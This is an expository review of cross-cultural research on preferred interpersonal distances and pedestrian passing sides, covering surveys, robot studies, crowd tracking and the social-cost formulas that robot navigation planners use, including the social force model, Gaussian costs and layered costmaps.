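The paper's results section gives the average preferred distances as 135.1 centimetres for strangers, 91.7 for acquaintances and 31.9 for close people, but these figures can't be right. Romania had the highest country average for strangers, at about 140 centimetres, and the English were near the middle of the ranking at about 100, so 135.1 is too high for a worldwide average. Creighton and colleagues list only ten European countries near or above 100. For close people, even the Norwegians, who stood nearest of all, averaged about 40, so the worldwide average cannot be 31.9.

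The same three numbers, 135.14, 91.72 and 31.85, appear in the regression table as the intercepts. An intercept is the model's prediction when every predictor equals zero. Unless the researchers rescaled the predictors, that means an age of zero, a Human Development Index of zero and an average temperature of 0 degrees Celsius. The standard error for 135.14 is 27 centimetres, which is far too large for the average of nearly 9,000 answers. Setting the Human Development Index to 0.8 and the temperature to 15 degrees lowers the prediction by 27 and 12 centimetres, to 96 centimetres, which is close to what the chart shows.

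The mistake matters because Sorokowska and colleagues offer their values as a reference for later work. An engineer who copied 135 centimetres into a robot as the human average would overstate the real figure by about a third. The paper gives the country averages in a chart and in its supplement. Gokmen and colleagues measured them off the chart with image software, while Chai and colleagues took them from the supplement, which is better.

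Even the correct averages come from marks on a drawing, and people may not stand where they say they would. Romanians put strangers at 140 centimetres and intimates at 50. That could mean they distinguish sharply between the two, or just that they were more willing to use the whole line.

Gokmen and colleagues found that, across 40 countries, COVID-19 spread more slowly in the spring of 2020 where people had preferred larger distances in 2013. This is weak outside evidence that the marks reflect behaviour, because the researchers used one predictor at a time and did not account for testing, lockdowns or crowding.

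### Differences within a country

Differences in preferred distance between countries matter to a robot designer mainly when they are large compared with the differences between people in the same country. If everyone in Croatia wanted a distance of 109 centimetres, a Croatian setting would be very useful.

Personal distance also varies within a country. *Do Islanders Have a More Reactive Behavioral Immune System?* cites the Croatian results from the 2013 data, in which the average distance to a stranger was 108.86 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 28.74. If the answers follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them fall between 80 and 138 centimetres, which covers nearly the whole range of national averages, from Argentina to Romania.

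This allows a rough estimate of how much of the variation lies between countries. The 42 averages run from about 80 to 140 centimetres. Assuming that they too follow a bell curve, a range of that size implies a standard deviation of about 14. Variances are squared standard deviations, and they add up, so the share that lies between countries is

14² / (14² + 28.74²) ≈ 0.19

or about a fifth. A standard deviation of 12 or 16 between countries would give 15% or 24%. The estimate also assumes that other countries vary as much internally as Croatia, which may be wrong. But the within-country spread would have to be half as large to bring the two shares level.

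The preferred distances of two Croatians picked at random would differ by about 32 centimetres on average, compared with about 16 centimetres between the averages of two countries picked at random. About a quarter of Croatians would be content to stand closer than the average American would.

A national average is a poor guide to the distance a particular person prefers. To satisfy 80% of Croatians, the criterion Gao and colleagues used for their humanoid, a robot would have to stop about 133 centimetres away. That is 24 centimetres more than the Croatian average, a larger gap than the 20 centimetres between the Croatian and American averages. The share of people a robot is meant to satisfy therefore matters at least as much as the country they live in.

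Nationality still accounts for a fifth of the variance in the survey's distances, which is a lot for one easily known fact about a person. A designer who knows nothing else could reasonably start from it. However, the survey measured how far apart people stand in conversation, not how much room they leave when passing, so its figures do not apply to a robot passing someone in a corridor.

### How the pandemic changed preferred distances

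National averages can also go out of date. In *COVID-19 and Social Distancing* (2024), Croy, Heller and colleagues compared two large international surveys with nearly 14,000 individual cases in total. The first took place two years before the pandemic and the second in May and June 2021, when infection rates had temporarily fallen. Preferred distances were 54% greater in the second survey. They rose in every country and for every kind of relationship, and most among people who thought themselves vulnerable to disease.

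A 54% increase adds 54 centimetres to a distance of one metre, almost as much as the gap between Argentina and Romania in 2013. It would raise Argentina's 80 centimetres to 123. By Lifehacker's reading of the 2013 chart, a preference for more than 120 centimetres put a country among the five with the largest preferred distances in the world. Robots programmed in 2021 with the 2013 values would have stood too close to people almost everywhere.

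The ranking might have stayed the same, since a proportional increase would not change the order, but the increase depended on how threatened people felt, which differed from place to place. *Social distancing between personal belongings during the COVID-19 pandemic* cites several studies in which people increased their distance only when they believed they were at risk, even where the real risk was high. This is compatible with the finding that distances rose in every country, since by 2021 there can't have been many countries where nobody was worried.

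In *Physical distancing and the perception of interpersonal distance in the COVID-19 crisis*, Welsch, Wessels and colleagues (2021) questioned 136 Germans over five weeks in March and April 2020, then again in August and October. Preferred distance rose during the first wave and afterwards varied with the number of infections in Germany. Participants also expected to keep more distance than before even once there was no risk of infection, though people are not always good at predicting their own habits.

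A table of national values should therefore include a date as well as a sample size. The second international survey was in mid-2021, so the 54% figure is no better a guide to the present than the 2013 averages. Neither can replace new measurements in the building where the robot works.

Croy and colleagues expected people to touch each other less during the pandemic, but participants reported more touching than before, even though they wanted more distance.

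### Germans and Arabs with two small robots

All these surveys concern distances between people, and far fewer researchers have compared how far people from different countries stand from robots. Eresha, Häring and colleagues (2013), in *Investigating the Influence of Culture on Proxemic Behaviors for Humanoid Robots*, chose Germans and Arabs, partly because participants from both groups were available and partly because the researchers expected a big difference. According to a textbook they cite, the normal distance for conversation is about 51 centimetres for European Americans and about 25 for Arabs.

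Twelve Germans and twelve Arabs, half of them women, took part. The two robots were Naos, the small humanoid that Obaid and colleagues used, and were switched on but did not move or speak. In one task, participants imagined the robots having a friendly chat and placed the second robot at a comfortable distance from the first. In the other, they placed the second robot and then themselves, as if joining the conversation.

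| Distance | Arabs | Germans |
|---|---|---|
| Between the robots, talking alone | 40 cm | 42 cm |
| Between the robots, with the person present | 60 cm | 59 cm |
| Between the person and the robots | 66 cm | 86 cm |

Arab participants stood 20 centimetres closer to the robots than German participants did, as Hall would have predicted. But both groups placed the robots a similar distance apart. Eresha and colleagues suggest that the participants didn't regard the robots as members of their own culture. If so, people apply their culture's rules to the space around themselves but not to the space between two robots.

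The 20-centimetre difference is very uncertain because each group had only twelve people. Eresha and colleagues report a p-value below 0.01, but a simple comparison of the two groups' averages and standard deviations gives one just under 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 40 centimetres. The result also conflicts with the 42-country survey, in which Saudis wanted much more distance than Germans. Twelve people also can't represent all Arab countries.

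Eresha and colleagues then applied the result to the robots' behaviour. Mostly the same people watched the two Naos chat to each other, notice them, walk over and say hello. Everyone saw both the Arab setting, in which the robots stopped 65 centimetres away, and the German setting, in which they stopped 85 centimetres away. The robots spoke gibberish so that what they said would not influence anyone.

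Half the Arabs and half the Germans preferred the Arab setting, and the rest preferred the German one. About half the participants hadn't noticed any difference in distance, and some were too unsettled by the gibberish and the robots' wandering gaze to care about it. Two Germans thought the robots were planning to attack. Among those who did notice the distance, five of six Arabs preferred the Arab setting and four of seven Germans preferred the German one. That leans towards Hall, but it is weak evidence because it comes from only thirteen people, picked out after the fact.

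A questionnaire about negative attitudes to robots predicted which distance people preferred better than culture did. Before meeting the robots, people who later preferred the closer setting scored 2.75 on average, and those who preferred the further one scored 3.68. Arabs and Germans scored almost the same. This agrees with the Croatian figures, where most of the variation was between individuals.

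### Argentinians, Americans, Chinese and Indians

*Cultural differences in how an engagement-seeking robot should approach a group of people* (Joosse, Poppe and colleagues, 2014) reports an online survey in which 86 people in the United States, 66 in Argentina and 29 in China saw still images of a robot approaching a group and rated how appropriate the approach was. In general, participants wanted the robot to stay out of people's intimate zone, as they would expect of a human.

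The Chinese participants accepted closer approaches than the Americans, and the Argentinians rated close approaches much as the Americans did. Hall's division predicts instead that Argentinians will accept closer approaches than both Americans and Chinese.

The Argentinian result is less odd than it seems. Argentina ranked first and the United States thirteenth in the 42-country survey, but their averages differed by only about 9 centimetres, which ratings of still pictures could easily miss. The Chinese result also has some support from studies of people. Gokmen and colleagues cite a comparison in which Americans in crowded queues kept their personal space while Chinese people stood almost in contact. Still, 29 online respondents are a small sample of China, and their ratings of pictures may not show how they would react to a robot driving towards them.

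A telepresence robot, which carries a screen and a camera, raises a different problem because a person drives it remotely. *My Telepresence, My Culture?* (2018) describes an online study in which 774 people in the United States and India played the operator in a simulation. The two groups kept different distances, in line with earlier research on spacing between people. This is by far the largest of the three studies with robots, but the operators met only simulated people, who could not step back or look annoyed.

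If the result holds outside the simulation, an operator in Bangalore who drives a robot around an office in Boston will keep the robot at Indian distances from people, and the people in Boston may find it rude. A company that trains robots on recorded demonstrations from remote operators in one country would likewise teach them that country's distances, perhaps without intending to.

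## How people walk past each other in different countries

A robot passing someone in a corridor has to choose a side before it can choose how much space to leave. Both the expected side and the expected gap may differ between countries. Passing slightly too close is slightly unpleasant, but taking the wrong side brings the robot face to face with the person it was trying to avoid.

### Choosing a side

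People walking past each other face a coordination problem of the kind Lewis described, so the better side for a robot to pass on depends on which side the people around it take.

Suppose 90 of every 100 people in a building keep right when they meet someone head-on, and the rest keep left. A robot that always keeps right will get in the way of 10 of them, and one that always keeps left will get in the way of 90. The robot therefore conflicts with fewer people if it keeps to the side most people use. In a narrow corridor, a robot that stays in the middle gets in everyone's way.

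Comfort changes gradually with distance and has no such tipping point. Neggers and colleagues fitted a curve to people's comfort when the robot Pepper passed on their right. On that curve, reducing the distance between the centres of the person and the robot from 75 to 70 centimetres lowers comfort from 5.4 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale. A designer who misjudges the local distance by five centimetres makes the robot a little less pleasant for everyone, but the robot can still get past them.

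In simulated crowds, too, mixed preferences about which side to pass on led to more collisions, but mixed preferences about personal space did not. *The Impact of Culture on Crowd Dynamics* (Fridman, Kaminka and Zilka, 2013) simulated 100 pedestrians on a pavement and varied the share who dodged to the right. Collisions were rarest when everyone preferred the same side and most common when the crowd was evenly split. When the simulation instead mixed pedestrians who kept large personal spaces with others who kept small ones, the evenly split crowd had the fewest collisions.

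The 1 − p figure is a worst case, calculated as if nobody reacts. People often drift to one side several metres before they reach the robot, and a robot that notices can move to the other side. The convention matters most when both are near the middle and neither has shown which way it will go.

Reacting can also fail, as when two people step aside to the same side and block each other again. Siebinga (2024), in *A Model of the Sidewalk Salsa*, simulated this with two pedestrians approaching each other at 1.3 metres a second on a sidewalk 2.5 metres wide. Each plans a path, assigns probabilities to where the other will go, and changes the plan when the risk of a collision seems too high. Two identical pedestrians who start in the exact middle sometimes dodge to the same side, notice, and dodge back together.

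Siebinga then made each pedestrian expect the other to favour one side, and ran each version 100 times. The dance became rarer when their expectations matched and more common when they were opposed. He changed only these expectations, not how the pedestrians planned their own paths. A robot that keeps right and a visitor who expects it to keep left are similar to his mismatched pair.

### Where a side preference comes from

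*Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds* (Moussaïd, Helbing and colleagues, 2009) measured side preference in a 1.75-metre-wide hospital corridor in Bordeaux. Cameras tracked forty people aged 18 to 30 as they walked up and down the corridor under three conditions: alone, past someone standing in the middle, and towards another walker. When the other person was off to one side, walkers kept their speed and only adjusted their direction. When the other person was straight ahead, they slowed down, which the researchers interpret as the moment of choosing a side.

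Walkers slightly preferred to pass a standing person on the right. The preference was much stronger when both people were walking, because each followed their own leaning and also adjusted to the other's. The researchers reproduced this in a model by giving every simulated walker a tiny bias to the right. In a simulated street, the same bias produced two lanes like those they had filmed on a Bordeaux shopping street, where they tracked 2,670 people.

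Moussaid, Garnier and colleagues (2010), in *Collective information processing and pattern formation in swarms, flocks and crowds*, explain the bias toward one side as the result of learning. At first, people are equally likely to dodge either way. Someone who gets past smoothly is a little more likely to use that side next time, so if a few more people happen to go right, going right works more often, and more people learn to do it. Either side can become the norm, and people favor the right in continental Europe and the left in Japan and Korea. Newcomers pick up the local side by imitation.

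This account explains why the preferred side varies between places and why it is stable within them. It can't predict which side people in a given town will prefer, since that depends on accidents nobody recorded. It is also based on simulations, because no one has watched a side preference form in a real population. Moussaïd and colleagues suggest looking for a preference in crowded places without cars, where people couldn't have copied it from the traffic.

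Zanlungo, Ikeda and Kanda (2012), in *A Microscopic “Social Norm” Model*, used laser sensors to track pedestrians in Osaka, Japan, for more than five hours in each of three underground corridors between a station and a shopping area. People clearly kept left, although the corridors were not crowded, and they tended to overtake on the right. The researchers modelled both habits by assuming that each walker expects the other to veer left and moves accordingly. Adding this expectation to two existing models reduced their mismatch with the recorded traffic by about a third in one and almost half in the other.

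The same researchers had earlier considered a simpler explanation, that people choose a side of the corridor without regard to anyone else. If so, keeping left would be a habit rather than a convention, and a robot on the wrong side would cause much less trouble.

Even where a side preference is strong, some people don't share it. *Go left or right?* (2019) reports experiments in which people standing around a circle all walked to the opposite point at the same time. Most detoured to the right, but several clearly preferred the left, and one went left every time. Crowding also changed the proportions going left and right somewhat, because people took the other side when their preferred one was full.

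### Does the passing side follow the driving side?

If people walked on the same side as they drive, a manufacturer could do much less measuring. Fridman and colleagues collected webcam footage from five countries, partly to see which way people dodged. The table shows their results and what those would mean for a robot if nobody reacted to it.

| Country | Cars keep | People who dodge right | Conflicts per 100, robot keeps right | Conflicts per 100, robot keeps left |
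|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | left | 77% | 23 | 77 |
| Canada | right | 63% | 37 | 63 |
| Iraq | right | 62% | 38 | 62 |
| France | right | 45% | 55 | 45 |
| Israel | right | 41% | 59 | 41 |

Pedestrians in England have the strongest preference for the right, although cars there drive on the left. Moussaid and colleagues also show a London crowd forming lanes on the right. A robot that kept left, as English traffic does, would get in the way of three out of four people.

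The other rows are less reliable. The researchers analysed only 45 minutes of video in total, with two people judging each clip. The cameras were on the Eiffel Tower, the London Eye and the Millennium Bridge, at the Western Wall in Jerusalem, at a mosque in Karbala and in downtown Vancouver, so many of the people filmed may have been tourists or pilgrims. That could be why the French figure differs from the results of the Bordeaux experiments, where people preferred the right.

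Sample size matters most when p is close to one half. By the usual rule of two standard errors, it takes about 1/(p − ½)² encounters to tell which side the majority chooses, which is 14 for England's 77% and 400 for France's 45%. A mistake does less harm in France, though, because choosing the wrong side there adds only ten conflicts per hundred encounters.

*Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation*, a review of social robot navigation, lists several planners that already keep robots to the right side of a corridor or favour passing people on the right. It also cites a reason not to apply the rule strictly in crowds, where some people walk on the left because they are about to turn left.

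People who only watch a robot may not care which side it takes. *Evaluating the comfort of robot paths in varying-width corridors* cites a finding that the national driving side made no significant difference to how observers rated a robot that followed the wall. In its own experiment, few of the Japanese participants mentioned traffic rules when they explained their preferences. But observers don't have to get out of the robot's way, so their ratings could easily miss problems that people have when passing it.

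### Late swerves in the United States and Israel

Xiao, Mead and Mirsky (2023), in *Bi-cultural Investigation of Collisions in Social Navigation*, tested what happens when people get almost no warning. People working for the researchers walked towards pedestrians on two university campuses while classes were changing. About a metre away, they swerved left or right, sometimes looking where they were going and sometimes looking the other way. If both people were walking at an ordinary 1.3 metres a second, the pedestrian had about 0.4 seconds to respond.

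The researchers counted an encounter as a full conflict when the two people gently bumped into each other, and as a partial conflict when they brushed past each other or one had to jump aside. They recorded 145 encounters in the United States, during an earlier experiment on gaze, and 100 in Israel. Full conflicts occurred in about 2% of the American encounters and 38% of the Israeli ones. Xiao and colleagues conclude that Israelis are less averse than Americans to contact with strangers.

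The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the setting might explain it. The American encounters took place in a hallway and the Israeli ones on an enclosed sidewalk, and the two may have differed in width and crowding. The study also used different confederates in each country, all native to it. An Israeli confederate who didn't mind a light collision may have done less to avoid one.

The figures for partial conflicts have a more basic problem. The paper's table sorts the same encounters twice, once by where the confederate looked and once by which way the confederate swerved, so both halves should give the same totals. Multiplying each percentage by its number of encounters gives the following counts.

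| | US, sorted by gaze | US, sorted by side | Israel, sorted by gaze | Israel, sorted by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conflicts | 3 | 3 | 38 | 38 |
| Partial conflicts | 53 | 53 | 13 | 45 |
| No conflict | 89 | 89 | 49 | 17 |

The American columns are consistent, but the Israeli ones leave it unclear whether the number of partial conflicts was 13 or 45 out of 100. Xiao and colleagues write that partial conflicts were much rarer in Israel than in the United States, where the rate was 37%. That is true if the Israeli number is 13, but if it is 45, partial conflicts were more common in Israel. The count of full bumps is the same either way, so the main finding doesn't change.

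The error also weakens the comparison between left and right swerves. In the United States, 46% of swerves to the left ended in some kind of conflict, against 31% of swerves to the right, as one would expect where most people keep right. The researchers call this difference significant, although a simple test on the reconstructed counts gives a p-value of about 0.08. In Israel the figures were 85% and 80%, which suggests no convention, but they come from the half of the table that may be wrong. The webcam footage from Jerusalem, where 41% dodged right, does suggest a weak preference there.

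Where the confederates looked made more difference than which side they swerved to. When American confederates looked away from the direction they were swerving, conflicts rose from 25% to 48%. In Israel, conflicts rose from 31% to 73%, if the gaze half of the table is correct. Pedestrians in both countries apparently used the other person's eyes or head to predict their path, and many robots have no eyes or head.

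### Overhead tracking at seven sites

A better comparison would film ordinary pedestrians in several countries and analyse all the footage in the same way. *ACME* (Marpally, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this. It presents a dataset from eight sites in five countries, built mainly to train and test learned navigation software. Teams steered robots through crowds at all eight sites, and a camera also filmed pedestrians from above at seven of them.

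| Site | Hours of overhead video | Pedestrian paths | Layouts compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| National University of Singapore | 10.0 | 31,848 | open, wide, narrow |
| Miraikan science museum, Japan | 12.4 | 21,322 | open, wide, narrow |
| Keio University, Japan | 3.8 | 5,095 | open |
| University of Bonn, Germany | 7.3 | 4,892 | open |
| University of Michigan, US | 5.1 | 3,728 | open, wide |
| George Mason University, US | 2.3 | 3,186 | wide |
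| Carnegie Mellon University, US | 2.7 | 1,987 | wide, narrow |
| University of Extremadura, Spain | none | none | none |

Software tracked each person through the video, and human annotators corrected its mistakes, such as swapping two people who crossed paths. The teams used a poster-sized printed marker or measured points, such as tile corners, to convert positions in the picture into metres on the floor. They also labelled each area as an open space, a wide corridor (four or five people across), a narrow corridor (one or two across) or another type of place.

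Marpally and colleagues then took every pair of moving people who came within four metres of each other and recorded the distance and direction from one person to the other when they were closest. If most people have others on their left at that moment, they are passing on the right.

In Germany and the United States, people overwhelmingly passed on the right. The pattern held at all three American sites, which is good evidence that it is not specific to one campus. In Singapore and at the Japanese museum, people tended to pass on the left in open areas and wide corridors, but the tendency was weaker in narrow corridors.

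The researchers conclude that people tend to pass each other on the side they drive on. Their data would fit a regional rule equally well, because the two countries where people drive on the left are both in Asia and the other two are Western. England could help separate the two explanations because it is a Western country where people drive on the left, and webcam footage from there contradicts the driving-side rule.

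The weak preference in the narrow Asian corridors may also reflect crowding more than culture. The Osaka corridors had light traffic, and people there clearly kept left, while the Singaporean and Japanese sites in ACME were busy, with many people following close behind one another. The count also includes people walking in the same direction, which could blur the pattern further. Two people passing head-on each have the other on the same side, but when one overtakes the other, one has their neighbour on the left and the other on the right, so overtaking adds to both sides of the count.

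The gaps between people walking differed less between countries than the surveys of conversational distance might suggest. In open areas, the gap in front of people was similar everywhere, though slightly smaller in Germany and slightly larger in the United States. In corridors, the gap in front was closer to 2.5 metres in the United States and Singapore. At the three sites with both open areas and corridors, people left less room at the sides in corridors.

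Marpally and colleagues take the narrower side gaps to mean that people tolerate less clearance where space is tight. They warn against attributing much of the difference between sites to culture, because two corridors with the same label can have different widths. Geometry also explains part of the narrowing. Two people who pass 3.5 metres apart in an open plaza count towards the average, although they may not have noticed each other, but nobody can pass at that distance in a corridor two metres wide. Engineers therefore can't simply copy these averages into a robot as passing clearances.

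Spain has no overhead data, so the comparison covers four of the five countries. Four-fifths of the paths come from Singapore and Japan. The sites also differed in more than country: the Asian sites were the crowded ones, all the Bonn locations were outdoors, and museum visitors walked slowly and stopped at exhibits. A robot designer can learn from ACME which side to try first in Michigan or Bonn, but not how much room Germans or Japanese people want when someone walks past.

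### Walking in single file

An experiment can remove most of these differences by giving people in both countries the same corridor and instructions. Chattaraj, Seyfried and Chakroborty did this with Germans and Indians in *Comparison of Pedestrian Fundamental Diagram Across Cultures* (2009). They used chairs and ropes to mark out a 17.3-metre loop that was too narrow for overtaking, and had groups of up to 34 people walk round it in single file. A camera recorded when each person entered and left a two-metre stretch.

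Alone on the loop, people in both countries walked at about the same speed, 1.27 metres a second in India and 1.24 in Germany. The difference appeared once there were others to follow. For each country, the researchers fitted a straight line,

h = a + bv

where h is the distance from one person to the next in metres, v is walking speed in metres a second, a is the distance at which people come to a standstill, and b is how much extra room they need as they speed up.

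| | a | b | Distance at 0.5 m/s | Speed with 30 people on the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.22 m | 0.89 s | 0.67 m | 0.40 m/s |
| Germany | 0.36 m | 1.04 s | 0.88 m | 0.21 m/s |

The last two columns follow from the formula. With 30 people on the loop, each person has 58 centimetres, and the Indian line moves almost twice as fast as the German one. Chattaraj and colleagues found that the Indian group was more disorderly as well as faster, and suggest that its members worried less about the space of the person in front. The distances include the walker's own body, so 22 centimetres at a standstill leaves almost no gap.

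Both differences between the lines are statistically significant, but the groups differed in more than nationality. The Indians were all men, walked outdoors and went clockwise, while the German group included women and went anticlockwise. The researchers think culture is only one of the causes and call for experiments with more cultures and other mixes of people. *Experimental examination of the alleged influence of cultural differences* (2022) compares Ghana with China and lists similar experiments in India, China and Palestine.

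A French experiment casts some doubt on the cultural explanation. *Properties of pedestrians walking in line* (2011) reports a standstill distance of 0.45 metres for France and a slope of 0.75 seconds, and concludes that pedestrians' behaviour has "a kind of universality". At a standstill, the French lines left about 9 centimetres more room than those in neighbouring Germany, which is well over half the difference between Germany and India. But the French needed less extra room as they sped up, so above roughly 0.3 metres a second the Germans kept further apart.

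## Social costs written by hand

The single-file experiments reduced the way people follow each other to a straight line with two numbers. An engineer who wants a robot not to crowd people has to do something similar: pick a formula that turns distance into cost, then pick its numbers. Both choices change how much room the robot leaves, sometimes in ways the engineer did not intend.

### The social force model

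A common starting point comes from crowd simulation. *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics* (Helbing and Molnár, 1995) proposed that pedestrians move as if forces were pushing and pulling them. These forces represent a person's motives rather than physical contact. One force pulls each simulated pedestrian towards their desired speed and direction over about half a second, while others push them away from walls and other people. The sum of the forces determines how the pedestrian accelerates.

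The push from another person comes from a potential, a quantity that rises as the two get closer:

V = V₀ exp(−b/σ)

Helbing and Molnár set V₀ to 2.1 m²/s² and σ to 0.3 metres. If the other person is standing still, b is the distance to them. The push is the slope of V, which is 7 m/s² at zero distance, 0.95 m/s² at 0.6 metres and 0.25 m/s² at 1 metre.

If the other person is walking, the zone stretches into an ellipse along their direction of travel. At an ordinary walking speed of 1.34 metres a second, V is at its maximum from the walker to a point 2.7 metres ahead, but only 1% of that one metre to the side. Simulated pedestrians therefore avoid stepping in front of someone much more strongly than they avoid walking beside them. People outside a pedestrian's field of view have half as much effect.

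In the simulations, opposing streams sorted themselves into lanes and took turns at a narrow door, as real crowds do. This is good evidence for the form of the model but only weakly supports the value of 0.3 metres, because other values would probably produce lanes too.

The distance a simulated pedestrian keeps from others depends on its target speed. If it walks straight at a person standing still and never steps aside, the forward pull and the backward push balance 29 centimetres from the person's centre at a target speed of 1.34 metres a second, and 17 centimetres away at 2 metres a second. Real people would step aside long before getting that close. A robot steered by such forces may not, and *Learning Human–Robot Proxemics Models from Experimental Data* (2025) notes that it can get stuck where the push and pull cancel out.

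### Why a hurried robot passes closer

A path planner makes a similar trade. Suppose passing a person at a distance of y metres has a social cost of w·exp(−y/B), where w is the cost at zero distance and B controls how quickly it fades. Moving aside also makes the path longer, at a cost of k per metre. The planner picks the y with the lowest total:

w·exp(−y/B) + k·y

At the best distance, moving out another centimetre saves exactly as much social cost as it adds in detour. Setting the slope of the total to zero gives

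y = B·ln(w/(kB))

With w = 10, B = 0.3 metres and k = 1, the robot leaves a gap of 1.05 metres. If an engineer raises k to 3 because deliveries are running late, the gap shrinks by nearly a third, to 0.72 metres, even though the setting for personal space hasn't changed. The balance of forces in the previous example follows the same formula, with V₀ for w, σ for B, and the desired speed divided by half a second for k.

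An engineer might enter a country's survey figure as B, since both are distances called personal space. The table shows what would happen with the 42-country survey's figures for distance from strangers if w stayed at 10.

| Value entered for B | Gap when k = 1 | Gap when k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 1.05 m | 0.72 m |
| 0.8 m (Argentina) | 2.02 m | 1.14 m |
| 1.4 m (Romania) | 2.75 m | 1.21 m |

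None of the robot's gaps for Argentina or Romania matches the figure the engineer typed in. The difference between the two countries is also wrong. It is 60 centimetres in the survey, but the robot's gaps differ by 73 centimetres when it has time and only 7 when it is in a hurry.

To get a gap of y, the engineer has to set w = kB·exp(y/B). With B at 0.3 and k at 1, a gap of 80 centimetres needs a w of 4.3, and a gap of 1.40 metres needs a w of 32. These values depend on k, so if someone later triples k, both gaps shrink by 33 centimetres unless w triples too.

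It isn't clear that the gap should stay fixed. Helbing and Molnár write that the distance people keep depends on crowding and on how fast they want to walk, so a robot that passes closer when it is busy behaves like a person in a hurry. But people may be less forgiving of a robot delivering a late lunch than of a running nurse.

### A Gaussian around each person

Many roboticists prefer a Gaussian, the bell-shaped curve of statistics, to an exponential. Kirby, Simmons and Forlizzi (2009), in *COMPANION*, built a planner that weighs conventions such as personal space and keeping to one side of a hallway when it chooses the whole route. In Kirby's model, the cost around each person has the form

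c = A·exp(−x²/2σₓ² − y²/2σₛ²)

where x is the distance in front of or behind the person, y is the distance to the side, and A is the cost at the centre. Giving σₓ a larger value in front than behind makes the zone egg-shaped.

Kirby's thesis, *Social Robot Navigation* (2010), describes how an engineer can change the robot's behaviour, either by adjusting the relative weights of the costs or by replacing a cost with one for a different local convention. Replacing the cost is easy for passing sides, since the engineer can mirror a keep-right cost to get a keep-left one. Changing the distance the robot keeps from people requires new weights, which are harder to get right.

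Lu (2014), in *Contextualized Robot Navigation*, had difficulty using Gaussian costs in an office hallway about 1.5 metres wide. He wanted the robot to move to one side as soon as it detected someone. When he raised the cost to make it do so, the robot sometimes went back to driving straight towards the person.

Lu then worked out why. His planner adds a basic cost P for every cell on the path, which corresponds to k. The best path depends on the ratio of P to the Gaussian's peak A. If P/A is above about 0.57, the best path goes straight through the person's position, and only the cells that the person's body occupies keep the robot from hitting the person. Just below 0.57, the best path jumps far to one side. In one of Lu's examples, raising P from 55 to 56 removes the whole detour.

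The jump comes from the shape of the curve. A Gaussian has a rounded top, so a small step away from the centre barely lowers the social cost and doesn't justify the extra distance. By Lu's formula, the smallest worthwhile detour is about 1.6 times σ. When σ is one metre, no value of A produces a path between zero and 1.6 metres from the person's centre. A robot 60 centimetres wide that should leave 40 centimetres beside a person 50 centimetres wide needs 95 centimetres between centres, which is impossible at that σ. The exponential cost comes to a point at the person, so the gap it produces changes smoothly.

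In tests with a real robot and a person, raising the penalty A widened the gap between them at first, but at the highest setting the robot went as close to the person as it could. An engineer who raises the penalty in response to complaints about crowding could therefore make the crowding worse. Lu complains that researchers too often publish only the settings that worked and leave out those that led to disastrous behaviour.

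### One layer for each rule

Lu also changed how robots store their costs. He worked with the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used collection of free robotics software whose navigation program kept all costs in a single grid. If a cell has a cost of 60, such a grid doesn't record whether the number comes from a nearby wall or somebody's personal space, so when the person walks away, the program can't determine how much to subtract.

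In Lu's layered costmap, each kind of information has its own layer. The program updates a shared grid in two passes. First it checks each layer in turn to find the area that has changed. Then the layers write their values into that area in a fixed order, and the planner uses the result. Each layer can add its costs to those below, replace them, or keep whichever is higher. ROS adopted the design as its default.

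An engineer can now add, remove or adjust one social rule without changing the others. Lu's examples include a layer with Kirby's Gaussians, one that raises the cost of the left side of a hallway, and one that marks places the robot should avoid, such as a particular person's office. Nahum and colleagues describe a later layer, from 2020, whose Gaussian changes shape with the person's activity, such as running or standing.

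Lu also proposes a "wagon ruts" layer that lowers the cost of floor where people often walk. With it, a robot would learn which side people pass on locally without anyone having to state the rule. But it would also copy mere habits, such as the hospital staff's preference for the window side.

For his own hallway, Lu replaced Gaussians with a cost that falls in a straight line from 140 on the person's side to 20 on the other. It applies along the whole hallway, so the robot moves over early. He tested it with 30 people who carried boxes past the robot. They walked slightly faster than when the robot used its standard navigation, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Lu calculates that a study of this size had only about a 20% chance of detecting the effect, so the result is weak evidence either way.

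### Costs for cutting through a group

Two people who stand and talk also treat the floor between them as theirs. The psychologist Adam Kendon called such an arrangement an F-formation. The usual forms are two people face to face, side by side or at a right angle, and a circle of three or more. If a robot's planner accounts only for individuals, it may find a low-cost path straight through the conversation, so some engineers add a separate cost for the space inside the group.

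Barnaud, Morgado and colleagues (2014), in *Proxemics models for human-aware navigation in robotics*, asked whether that extra cost is necessary. They used a 1973 experiment by Michael Efran and James Cheyne, in which two people stood talking in a corridor, 0.61 to 1.37 metres apart. More than 1,200 passers-by either walked between them or squeezed behind one of them. The further apart the two stood, the more people walked between them.

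Barnaud and colleagues simulated a robot in the same corridors, using 8,091 combinations of formulas and settings, and compared its choices with those of the passers-by. The table gives the best overall result for each kind of cost.

| Costs used | Typical error in the share walking between |
|---|---|
| Personal space only | 8.4 percentage points |
| Personal space and a constant group cost | 8.4 |
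| Personal space and a bell-shaped group cost | 8.3 |
| Constant group cost only | 23.0 |
| Bell-shaped group cost only | 28.3 |

Adding a group cost to personal space hardly improved the match. A somewhat larger zone in front of each person had the same effect, because the zones of two people facing each other already cover the space between them. With the larger zone, a robot would not need to detect who is talking to whom, which is difficult. However, this result has been shown only for two people standing close together. In a wide circle, the middle may be too far from everyone for personal-space costs to keep a robot out.

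The best-fitting settings are less informative. The variance in front of a person was 1.5 square metres for the first corridor and 1.3 for the second, but the variance at the side ranged from 0.3 to 1.5 across the three corridors. All the fits were close, so very different zones can explain the same choices. Barnaud and colleagues conclude that personal space extends further in front than behind. The Eindhoven participants wanted the opposite when a robot passed them, but they weren't in the middle of a conversation.

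*Learning Human–Robot Proxemics Models from Experimental Data* presents a more recent cost model, also based on conversations. It uses recordings in which a newcomer walks round a group of three and then joins it. The researchers divided the two-metre square around each person into 3,600 cells and counted how often others walked through each. They gave a high cost to cells that nobody entered and a low cost to busy ones. Then they fitted a skew-normal curve, a lopsided version of the Gaussian, to these costs. They chose the type of curve themselves and estimated its seven parameters from the data.

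In a simulation, a robot with this cost drove around three people, while one that treated them as ordinary obstacles drove between them. Ten people who watched videos gave the robot good ratings. The test was small and nobody stood in the robot's path, so it shows that the cost works in a planner but gives little evidence that people would be comfortable near the robot.

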